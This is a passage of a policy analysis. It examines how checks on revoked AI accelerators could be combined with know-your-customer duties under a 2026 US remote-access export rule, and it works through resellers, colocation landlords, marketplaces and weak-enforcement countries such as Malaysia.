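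## How the chip check would join know-your-customer duties

Cloud providers outside the United States already keep know-your-customer (KYC) files, which their suppliers ask about. Since 19 November 2026, a provider that can't explain how it checks its customers may be unable to buy more accelerators. If it kept its chip-check results in the same files, its suppliers, its lenders and BIS would have a reason to read those results.

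A revocation check covers the accelerator, while a know-your-customer (KYC) check covers whoever is using it. If makers began to revoke diverted chips, the revocation check would also cover whether the accelerator is somewhere it is allowed to be.

### Valid and revoked chips, permitted and restricted customers

US chip rules single out companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Renting to such a company isn't always unlawful. A small rental may need no licence, so the provider has to look further before it refuses.

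| Accelerator | Customer | What the provider should do | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Permitted | Rent it out | Ordinary cloud business |
| Valid | Restricted-country company | Find out whether it needs a US licence | Chinese companies renting in Southeast Asia |
| Revoked | Permitted | Quarantine the chip and keep the customer | None made public |
| Revoked | Restricted-country company | Quarantine the chip and review the customer | None made public |

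There is plenty of evidence that companies from restricted countries rent valid chips. According to The National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, partly because data centres there were selling computing power to Chinese companies. Datasection, a Japanese company, reportedly has a contract to supply computing power from Japan to Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Lawfully bought chips used in this way would pass attestation. The contract wouldn't by itself show that either company had broken the law, since US export controls were widely understood to allow such rentals until November 2026.

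KYC checks, conversely, can miss a revoked chip when the customer is legitimate. If the neocloud with 1,000 used H100s rents one of its 40 revoked chips to a hospital, KYC checks on the hospital will find no problem. The provider should move the hospital's work to another machine, but it has no reason to drop the hospital as a customer.

SemiAnalysis reported that Chinese clouds were offering re-exported H100s. This is probably the closest example of a revoked chip being rented to a company from a restricted country, although nobody is known to have revoked those chips.

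A provider that finds a Chinese customer using a revoked chip has reason to investigate, but the finding is weak evidence of smuggling until the provider knows why the maker revoked the chip. Suppose the provider runs 100,000 accelerators, 60 of them revoked, and rents 5% of its capacity to companies from restricted countries. Chance alone would put about three revoked chips with those customers.

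### How customer checks became a condition of supply

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some of those who trained large AI models. The department does not appear to have issued a final version.

In May 2025, BIS took a different approach and advised chip sellers to ask more questions of the companies that rent chips out. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags, two of which are specific to data centres and clouds. An exporter should be suspicious if a data centre can't affirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it is ordering, or if a cloud provider can't affirm that its users aren't headquartered in China.

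BIS recommended written statements from data centres, backed by site visits or independent auditors, and extra scrutiny of sites able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers. It also suggested asking cloud providers to declare that they weren't supplying advanced chips to train AI models for companies from restricted countries. In its guidance, BIS asked for a list of the items in a sale and their export classifications, but it didn't ask anyone to identify individual chips or check their certificates.

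These questions had limited legal force. Under the guidance, selling chips to a cloud that trained models for a Chinese company might require a licence if the seller knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Knowing that the company would use the model for an ordinary chatbot wasn't enough.

BIS also requires customer checks for some chips sold inside China. Conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 require the final recipient of certain licensed chips to run "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

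### The 12-million threshold

The remote access rule replaces the military condition with a threshold for how much computing power a customer can reach. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, while BIS was still inviting comments. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced accelerator, or a server containing one, if it knows that the item is going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". BIS reviews applications case by case.

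Total processing performance (TPP) is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips in a group.

BIS didn't convert the threshold into numbers of chips, but The National Law Review did:

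- For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, so 758 chips cross the threshold. They would fill 95 servers.
- For the B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 is 333.3, so 334 chips cross it.

This threshold is low for a data centre. At about 10 kilowatts a server, 95 H100 servers draw roughly 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size BIS singled out for extra scrutiny in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

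It is also far stricter than Heim and Egan's suggestion to start KYC at 10^26 operations. A customer with 757 H100s, working at 16-bit precision and 40% of the chips' top speed, would need more than ten years to do that much computing. The thresholds measure different things, though. Heim and Egan wanted to count the computation a customer had bought, but TPP is a rate, so a company that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon has access to as much aggregate TPP as one that rents them for a year.

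A provider with only one data centre may reach an older limit before the new threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that section 744.23 already covers chips supplied for a restricted-country company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than half the computing power. If the neocloud's 1,000 H100s were all the computing power in its building, a Chinese customer could rent 757 of them and stay under the new threshold, but would pass the older limit at 501.

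### Linked data centres and customers' customers

Under the rule, a provider has to add up a customer's capacity across "linked data centres", which are sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If a provider rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Frankfurt, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. Together they supply about 12.7 million, and the rental needs a licence if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises providers to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country companies from the rest.

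If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same site, the rule doesn't clearly settle whether to combine the two totals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A cautious provider would add them together, since the rule refers to access by "companies" in the plural.

A single company might also rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. It would appear to stay under the threshold at each one, and the providers might not know about the other rentals. Heim and Egan wanted officials to watch for this kind of split purchase.

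The rule also covers indirect access. A provider may need a licence to serve a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a restricted-country company, helps train them, or supplies models to one. The last condition covers a lot of ordinary business. A Singapore software firm that trains a model on 800 H100s and sells it to a Chinese retailer seems to be included, although the retailer never uses the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that providers may have to change their contracts to find out about these arrangements, and their customers may have to change theirs too.

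Ordinary KYC would rarely reveal such a sale, because it identifies the customer's owners, and the Chinese retailer owns no part of the customer. The provider would have to ask what the customer plans to do with the model, and ask again if the customer's business changed.

A data centre operator can also need a licence long after its chips arrive. If a foreign data centre starts to supply computing power above the threshold to a restricted-country company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips do not move. The operator then needs a licence even if it took no part in the original export. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

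A valid accelerator could therefore become a diverted one without being moved. If the neocloud rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company without the required licence, those chips would have gone to a user that their authorisation didn't allow. If NVIDIA ever adopted a policy of revoking diverted chips, it could then have grounds to revoke all 800, and the next customer would be renting revoked chips because of the previous customer's rental.

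The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there involves no export. This leaves an odd gap, since a Chinese company could apparently rent chips in Texas without the licence it would need to rent them in Malaysia. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to check the identity of foreign customers, but not to get a licence to serve them.

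### Notices, records and the February deadline

A supplier has to learn about its customer's customers before it ships anything. Note 3 to the new section says the supplier should obtain information about the foreign data centre's KYC checks and be able to produce it. The information must cover whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. An article in National Law Review (2026) adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of this information.

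If a data centre refuses to hand over such details, or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The data centre therefore won't get its chips if it doesn't answer, which gives it a much stronger incentive to answer than it now has to look for revoked chips.

A supplier that ships without a licence must also send the recipient a notice. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the notice must explain that using the chips to supply more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies requires a licence, that whoever changes their use in this way must get the licence, and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance. The supplier must keep a record of the notice. The notice doesn't have to list the chips' device certificates, but a supplier could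 easily attach a list so that the buyer starts with a record of what it should have received.

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. BIS has said that any that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

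The 90-day provision is hard to apply because it doesn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the term to cover anything over 12 million TPP. A provider with a Chinese customer using 600 H100s is probably safe on that reading, but it would be relying on a law firm's guess.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to rank products or posts, are excluded. To qualify, a system must do nothing else, and it can't generate text, images, software or other new content. Whoever uses the exclusion must report to BIS the restricted-country company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives, and the checks that support the claim. However, Katten found a passage in BIS's explanation suggesting that providers serving recommender systems can continue for only 90 days before they need a licence.

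A provider would struggle to verify that a customer runs only a recommender system. Recommender systems and chatbots can run on the same accelerators, and a company could replace one with the other overnight. Confidential computing makes verification harder by hiding the customer's work from the provider.

The chip check and the customer check can conflict. A provider that kept its H100s in confidential-computing mode to attest them would see less of what its customers were doing. The provider could avoid most of this conflict by attesting each chip only on arrival and relying on the chip's stored certificate after that. Blackwell chips don't have this problem.

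### Whether BIS had the authority

For years BIS held that export law didn't cover cloud computing of this kind. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

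BIS answers that it is regulating hardware. The EAR already controls transfers within a foreign country, and BIS counts a change in how someone uses a chip as a transfer. This theory predates November 2026, since the May 2025 guidance applied it to chips cloud providers already held, though only where the provider knew of a military-intelligence or weapons use.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the result as requiring licences "based on services provided through the use of items". The difficulty is that a rule about how people use hardware can end up controlling a service that BIS had said it didn't control. Wiley read the change more narrowly, as greatly reducing the scope of the old position without completely overturning it.

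BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act is the most awkward evidence against the view that it already had this power. The bill would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology through the cloud. According to WilmerHale, Congress described the bill as an expansion of the government's authority, and it had some support from both parties but hadn't become law when BIS released the rule. However, agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have, to avoid losing in court, so BIS's support for the bill doesn't settle the question.

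The press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale take this as a sign that government agencies, too, were split over whether to issue it.

The 90-day provision looks like the weakest part. If a data centre has served the same Chinese company with the same chips since 2025, there is no new event that BIS could call a transfer. WilmerHale finds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may matter more in practice, because a neocloud that expects to buy Blackwell chips next year can't easily risk challenging the provision in court.

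BIS says section 744.23 "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that restricted-country companies receive themselves, and it advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centres "contestable", and the May 2025 guidance gives the firm's view some support. The guidance listed the controls that might apply when cloud providers trained models for Chinese companies, and tied them to military and weapons uses. If serving a Chinese company as the main user of a data centre was already enough to require a licence, the guidance would have been an obvious place to say so.

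A requirement to check for smuggled chips would avoid much of this dispute. General Prohibition Ten already restricts the use of smuggled chips. The government would still need authority to make foreign providers run the check, but it wouldn't have to treat renting out computing power as a kind of export.

### Putting both results in one file

As law firms describe it, the remote access rule includes no check for revoked chips. Jones Day and A&O Shearman describe duties to find out about customers, their owners and their uses. The rule also requires monthly reports on some shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion. National Law Review lists the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity among the fields in these reports, but no serial number or certificate. A provider would therefore add the revocation check by choice, or because a supplier or lender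 asked for it.

The provider would need three linked records. The first would describe each customer, including its owners, its parent's headquarters, its stated use, and the evidence for each of these. The second would list each chip's device certificate, purchase order, latest attestation and latest revocation result, including any reason the maker gave. The third would show which customer had which chips, and when. Many providers already keep most of the third record for billing.

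Suppose a robotics firm in Singapore rents 64 servers with 512 H100s in total from a cloud provider, and a Chinese company then buys the firm. The firm is now a restricted-country company, but its access to about 8.1 million TPP is under the threshold. Renting it another 32 servers would raise the total to about 12.2 million TPP, so the provider would need a licence first. Now suppose NVIDIA revokes one of the 512 chips. The provider could see from the allocation record that the firm had used the chip since March and a hospital had used it before then, so it would know whom to warn.

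The chip check also makes the customer calculation more reliable. An attestation result gives the chip's hardware model, so the provider can work out TPP from the installed hardware instead of a label or an old invoice. For example, a customer with 700 H100s has access to 11.1 million TPP and needs no licence under the new section, while one with 700 B200s has access to 25.2 million.

Some parties should see only part of the file. Each customer should be able to see the status of the chips it has used, but not who else used them. A lender mostly needs the chip records, since the chips are its collateral. A supplier has to learn enough about the provider's customers to satisfy Note 3, and it would make sense for the provider to share totals and a description of the checks before any names. If the supplier is NVIDIA, it is also a competitor, which gives the provider good reason to withhold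 a customer list. BIS could ask for more.

No known law requires a provider to report a revoked chip, so it would have to set its own triggers. A reasonable set might be:

| What the provider learns | What it does first | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's key may have leaked | Quarantines the chip | Customers who used it |
| The maker revoked a chip without giving a reason | Quarantines the chip and asks the maker | Customers who used it, with an update once the reason is known |
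| The maker revoked a chip because of diversion | Stops renting it and calls a lawyer | BIS, and the lender if the loan requires it |
| A restricted-country company wants capacity that would take it over the threshold | Holds back the extra capacity | BIS, in a licence application |
| A customer won't reveal its owners | Refuses or suspends service | The supplier, if it asks |

The provider's contracts would need to permit these steps. Katten recommends clauses that let a provider audit customers and suspend or end service over restricted-country use. A similar clause could let the provider move a customer off a revoked chip at short notice.

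BIS could also connect the two checks without a new rule. The remote access rule lets it notify a company, through what WilmerHale calls "is informed" letters, that "specified" items need a licence because they might end up in the restricted use. Nothing in the firm's description rules out specifying items by serial number, and such a letter would put the provider on notice about particular chips. But BIS sends these letters to one company at a time, so they would suit a known batch of chips better than the whole market.

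A more ambitious step would be to extend Note 3 to chips. At present a provider may lose its supply if it can't explain its customer checks, but it risks little by never checking for revoked accelerators. BIS could presume that a data centre is hosting diverted chips if the data centre refuses a supplier's request for attestation and revocation results. Providers would then have to attest their existing machines before they could buy new ones. This would be tolerable for a neocloud with Blackwell chips but a serious nuisance for one with thousands of H100s in ordinary mode. BIS would also need an exception for A100s and other chips that can't attest.

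## Resellers, leased capacity and marketplaces

A provider that owns the chips and signs the customers can easily keep records of both in one file, but providers often do only one of these. A neocloud may have full records of its accelerators but not know who uses them, because only the reseller, which has never seen the machines, knows the customers.

The table shows the usual position in four common arrangements, though contracts vary. Challenging a chip here means sending it a random number to sign, which is how attestation starts.

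| Arrangement | Who can challenge the chip | Who can end the contract | Who knows the final user | Who loses money if the chip is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud leasing from a neocloud | The neocloud, or the large cloud once it controls the machine | Either, as the lease allows | The large cloud | The neocloud, unless the lease makes the large cloud pay anyway |
| Reseller of cloud time | The provider between rentals, the user during one | The provider can drop the reseller, and the reseller can drop the user | The reseller | The provider, and the reseller if it owes refunds |
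| Marketplace | The machine's owner, or the renter | The marketplace can remove the listing | The marketplace, as far as it checks accounts | The machine's owner |
| Colocation | The tenant | The landlord, if the lease allows | The tenant | The tenant, and the landlord if the tenant leaves |

### Leasing from a neocloud

A large cloud provider that runs short of accelerators can lease whole clusters from a neocloud and resell them under its own name. NVIDIA leases capacity this way for DGX Cloud, and its published requirements show what a powerful buyer can ask for.

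NVIDIA wants every server to have an identifier that never changes, even while it is away for repair. It also wants to look up each server's repair history, including when a repair began and ended, what kind of part was faulty and what the neocloud did about it.

NVIDIA accepts a stable substitute for a GPU's serial number, which is enough to show that someone has replaced the GPU. But the substitute cannot be checked against a list of diverted serial numbers, so a buyer concerned about diversion would have to require the real serial number or a device certificate.

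NVIDIA's requirements on hardware identity, firmware and repairs don't include having the neocloud check whether a GPU is revoked. NVIDIA has little need for that requirement because it runs the status service and could query it about the machines it leases. Other large clouds would have to require the check in their leases. NVIDIA offers its requirements as a reference for the rest of the industry, so if it added a line about revocation, other companies might adopt it in their contracts with fairly little effort.

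### Resellers, and what Reuters found in 2024

The best-documented resale cases concern customers rather than smuggled chips. In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 Chinese public tender documents showing that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology through cloud services over the previous year. Four of them named AWS as their provider but used Chinese intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*.

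Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through a company called Yunda Technology on AWS servers with A100s and H100s. A research institute in Suzhou, part of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), sought 500 servers with eight A100s each. A company in Hefei supplied them, but the documents didn't name the cloud provider. The US government put USTC on the Entity List in May, so a supplier that screened it in April would have found no listing.

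Sichuan University instead bought access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, again through an intermediary. Tom's Hardware puts the purchase at 40 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, while SiliconANGLE's *Chinese organizations use public cloud to access restricted AI chips* (2024) puts it at 40 billion. A customer who buys tokens never controls a machine and has no chip to challenge.

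The chips in these cases may all have been lawful. AWS told Reuters that it complied with US law, and SiliconANGLE noted at the time that the rules did not prohibit leasing such chips through the cloud.

The law has since changed. The remote access rule covers access through intermediaries, so a foreign data centre can no longer limit its checks to the reseller. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who signs the contract and, separately, who ultimately benefits from the computing.

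The rule would still not cover some of the 2024 purchases. At $2 per GPU per hour, $28,000 rents an eight-GPU server for about 73 days, and a server of H100s has only about 1% of the 12 million TPP that triggers the licence requirement. The Suzhou order was much bigger, at 4,000 A100s. Each A100 has a TPP of 4,992, for a total of about 20 million, so the order would need a licence today if the servers were in a foreign data centre and BIS treats universities the same way as companies.

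Renting now also extends well beyond university tenders. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The forecast suggests why BIS cares more about who is behind the reseller than about the reseller's chips.

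### Strangers' machines

Akash Network is a marketplace where independent owners rent out their computers. It has relied on auditors to confirm that these owners have the hardware they advertise.

Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* acknowledges that checking hosts' hardware manually is hard to keep up as the number of hosts grows. Automatic payments make the problem worse, because a host could be paid for an H100 it doesn't own before anyone checks. The paper proposes attestation, with the renter relying on the result.

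In Akash's examples, a renter's policy might check the chip's model, whether its firmware is up to date, and whether the job started in a protected environment. The examples don't include revocation or export history. A policy could easily check revocation, though, because NVIDIA's tools already return revocation status.

The project covers only testing and documenting the settings that hosts need, and is estimated to finish at the end of May 2026. It doesn't commit the marketplace to removing hosts that fail. The GPUs must be H100s or H200s in confidential-computing mode, so hobbyists with gaming cards can't take part, and requiring every host to attest would shut out many honest people.

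If the decision is left to renters, someone who wants cheap computing for a weekend may not care that a chip is revoked, particularly if it was revoked for diversion and their data are safe. A marketplace that wanted to refuse such chips would have to make passing the check a condition of listing, or at least display the result beside the price. It's less clear who would enforce that on a decentralised marketplace.

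### The landlord who never logs in

Colocation landlords can act against a tenant, though in a recent case they did so without checking any chips. In late November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and several of its units on the Entity List. One of those units, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia from the landlord DayOne. DayOne began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was cutting ties, and planned to end the contracts within 90 days, according to sources cited in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*.

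DayOne had strong reasons to hurry. It had paused a multibillion-dollar share sale in the United States and would need to remove every link to Megaspeed to win investors back. The Malaysian government was also preparing to advise data centres against hosting any of the seven blacklisted companies, according to *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix*.

Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site in February, after US officials started investigating the company. It gave Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, all 68.4 megawatts reserved for Megaspeed, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*. Megaspeed denies trafficking chips or renting computing power to Chinese companies.

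A landlord that can find a new tenant so quickly loses little by evicting the old one. But the evicted tenant keeps the chips, because it owns the servers. ServerNews calls the fate of the NVIDIA machines in Bridge's halls a key open question. If the machines were diverted, sending them away would mean investigators lost the only address they had for them. If the landlord knew they were smuggled, General Prohibition Ten might also bar it from helping to move them.

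Eviction is far too strong a response to a single revoked chip. Data centre landlords have traditionally signed tenants to contracts of five to ten years that can be ended early only on narrow grounds, according to Mondaq's *Data Centre Customer Contracting*. A lease signed in 2024 probably doesn't mention revocation, and the tenant has no obligation to renegotiate it.

Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) advises landlords to include in new leases a promise by the tenant to follow US law and a right to terminate if it doesn't, preferably with the remaining rent due immediately. The law firm warns that landlords may face liability over restricted GPUs in their buildings even if the GPUs belong to a tenant or subtenant.

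A lease clause would be more workable if it gave the tenant perhaps 14 days to remove or explain a revoked accelerator, and let the landlord end the lease only if the tenant refused. A tenant would fight a clause that made it pay years of rent over one chip with a bad certificate.

### Carrying the check along the chain

Companies can pass the check along in three ways, and most chains would need some of each.

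Contract terms are the cheapest way for a large cloud to keep revoked accelerators out of the capacity it leases from a neocloud. The large cloud requires the neocloud to attest every accelerator on delivery and after repairs, replace revoked ones within a fixed time, and hold its own suppliers to the same terms. Export law already works a little like this, since the remote access rule requires suppliers who ship without a licence to tell the recipient its obligations.

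Terms that pass the duty down to resellers also have to require the provider to reimburse them for refunds. Suppose a reseller rents out a server for $16 an hour and keeps 10% of that. If its customer finds revoked chips and gets a week's rent back, but the provider won't reimburse the reseller, the reseller loses the $2,419 it paid the provider. It would need nine weeks of margin on that server to make up the loss, so it would prefer that its customers never check.

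Contract terms also can't be passed along a chain of companies once one of them refuses to sign. For example, nobody can bind the previous owner of 1,000 used H100s if it no longer responds. Greenberg Traurig adds that an intermediary's failure to get information typically won't protect a landlord that ignored red flags.

The owner can also forward its attestation results to the buyer. The signatures prevent a reseller from altering a result, but not from leaving one out or sending an old one. The buyer therefore needs to know how many accelerators it is paying for, so that it can notice missing results, and it should choose the random number used in the attestation itself, so that it can detect old ones.

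The tenant can run the check instead, but only if it controls the machine's software. This rules out anyone who buys tokens and some who rent a slice of a GPU. With H100s, the host must also turn on confidential-computing mode.

### One swapped server

In a hypothetical chain, a neocloud owns 20 servers holding 160 H100s and keeps them in confidential-computing mode. A large cloud leases all 20 and rents four to a drug company.

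On 1 March the neocloud attests every accelerator, finds that all 160 have good certificates, and forwards the signed results to the large cloud, which passes them to the drug company. On 10 March one server breaks down, and the neocloud replaces it with a used one from a broker. Two of the replacement's eight accelerators are revoked, but the neocloud doesn't repeat the check. On 15 March the drug company starts work on four servers, including the replacement.

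| Safeguard | Does it reveal the swap? | Does it reveal the two revoked chips? |
|---|---|---|
| The neocloud's promise not to supply revoked chips | No | No |
| The results forwarded on 1 March | No | No |
| Daily revocation queries on the certificates from 1 March | No | No |
| Repair records and GPU identifiers | Yes, if the neocloud reports honestly | Not without a further query |
| New results on 15 March, using the large cloud's random number | Yes, unless the neocloud cheats | Yes, unless the neocloud cheats |
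| The drug company's own check on 15 March | Yes, if it compares certificates with the old results | Yes |

The daily queries miss the two revoked accelerators in the large cloud's lease because they check chips that are no longer there. The old server's eight certificates are all still good, so the large cloud would get 160 good responses every morning.

New results would show 152 familiar certificates and eight new ones. The neocloud could hide this by sending the large cloud's random number to the old server, if that server's GPUs still worked, and returning their replies instead of the new GPUs' replies. That would be a lot of effort to conceal two chips, but it would make more sense if the neocloud had knowingly bought hundreds.

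The drug company is harder to fool because it can check from inside the machine it is using, as long as it checks the server's processor too.

But the drug company found the problem partly by luck. Renting four of the 20 servers at random would have given it only a one in five chance of getting the replacement. Other tenants might have caught it if they had checked. The large cloud, which leases all 20, can check every machine and has more reason to.

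If the neocloud rents space from a colocation landlord, the landlord might notice the swap without logging in to any server. Landlords often offer "remote hands", staff who install and remove equipment for tenants (TechTarget, *Guide to colocation and how to choose a provider*). Their work log would record that one server left on 10 March and another arrived, which is enough reason to ask for a new check.

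Once the drug company finds the revoked chips, it can refuse the server, but it has no contract with the neocloud. Only the large cloud can demand a replacement from the neocloud, and only the neocloud can go back to the broker. Unless the contracts require each company to pass the complaint to its supplier, the large cloud might give the server to a customer who doesn't check.

### Confidentiality

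Landlords and marketplaces can object that they should not inspect customers' machines, because privacy is a large part of what many tenants pay for. A landlord may have promised in the lease not to look, and a marketplace that logged in to a host's server during a rental might expose the renter's data.

The objection is right about logging in, but the tenant can run an identity check itself and hand over the result. The result identifies the chip and its firmware but reveals nothing about the workload.

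A full set of check results shows the landlord how many accelerators a tenant has, which models they are, and whether any run old firmware with known weaknesses. A landlord that also rents out GPUs could use this against a tenant it competes with. The tenant could reduce the risk by giving the results to an independent auditor, who would tell the landlord only how many chips passed and which ones didn't.

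The law firm Greenberg Traurig already suggests that landlords go further than this by finding out who owns and uses the GPUs, getting details of the export licence, and having customers certify what they won't use the service for. A tenant that has provided this information can't easily claim that its chips' certificates are too sensitive to share.

A dishonest tenant is more of a problem than a private one, because it can leave the smuggled chips off the list. But the landlord, unlike a reseller, can check the electricity meter. At about 10 kilowatts a server, 18 megawatts could run up to 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s. If a tenant drawing close to 18 megawatts sent in certificates for only 8,000 H100s, the landlord should ask what the other 8 megawatts were for. Storage and networking equipment would explain some of it. The landlord could then pick a few racks at random and watch the tenant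 run the check on a screen that shows only the results.

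## Neoclouds where export enforcement is weak

A landlord that monitors its tenant's electricity use may know more about the chips in its building than the local government does. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips". He had asked the United States for a list of companies importing NVIDIA's AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

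A neocloud in a country with weak export enforcement has little reason to fear local inspectors. It would probably refuse revoked chips only if NVIDIA, the US government or a business partner would penalize it for hosting them.

### Four tests of enforcement

"Weak enforcement" can easily become a label for any country Washington is unhappy with. Four questions make it easier to check:

- Does local law restrict the re-export of advanced chips?
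- Do inspectors visit data centres and identify individual chips?
- Must data centres disclose who owns them and who uses them?
- Does the government help BIS check chips on its territory?

When BIS reviews licences for countries it regards as risky, it must now consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review.

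Malaysia regulates exports of AI chips, but its rules are hard to enforce. Its Strategic Trade Act dates from 2010, and in July 2025 the trade ministry added requirements for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Johari said some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Within a week he also said he had not yet seen documents showing that any tenant had done this, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Both statements may be true, but the government can't prosecute anyone for suspected re-exports without shipping papers.

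The government also quickly changed its position on Speedmatrix, the local unit of Megaspeed. On 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate the company and couldn't see which law would apply if it had bought GPUs for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). By 18 November the government was investigating, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

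Malaysia's planned disclosure law would fill some of the gaps. Data centres would have to report the number of GPUs they import, their electricity use, their location and their operator. The government has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running. But the requirement would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, and the government doesn't expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers, and that colocation landlords may not know who ultimately uses the computing power.

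Electricity records can't reliably show whether an operator still has all the chips it imported. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and a B200 1,000 watts, but neither necessarily draws that much in practice, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains. Suppose an operator imports 1,000 H100s and secretly sends 300 to China. At full rated power, the remaining 700 draw 490 kilowatts. All 1,000 would draw the same amount at 70% of their rated power, so the meter reading alone doesn't reveal whether chips are missing or underused. An almost empty building would still show up in the records, and Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity that they reserve and don't use, which would make such a building more expensive to keep.

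Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. The serial number would be the most useful item on the form for revocation, because a manufacturer could use it to identify a particular key, which it couldn't do with a count of imported GPUs.

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it would act against businesses that use Singapore to evade them and would help the United States carry out checks there. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue in 2025 figures but used only 1% of the chips, because most never enter the country. Wong said the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use the chips that do.

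Cooperation can also fail on the American side. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigation into server purchases despite repeated requests, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*.

Much less is documented about Thailand and Indonesia. Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, described both as hubs for chips bound for China or rented to Chinese AI companies. He cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on NVIDIA servers in Thailand. That is evidence of remote access, but it doesn't show that anyone smuggled the servers.

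| Test | Malaysia | Singapore | Thailand and Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export law | Has controlled US-made AI chips since July 2025 | Does not enforce foreign controls, but acts against evasion through Singapore | No clear public record for AI chips |
| Inspections | None specified in the planned law | Has worked with US site checks | No clear public record |
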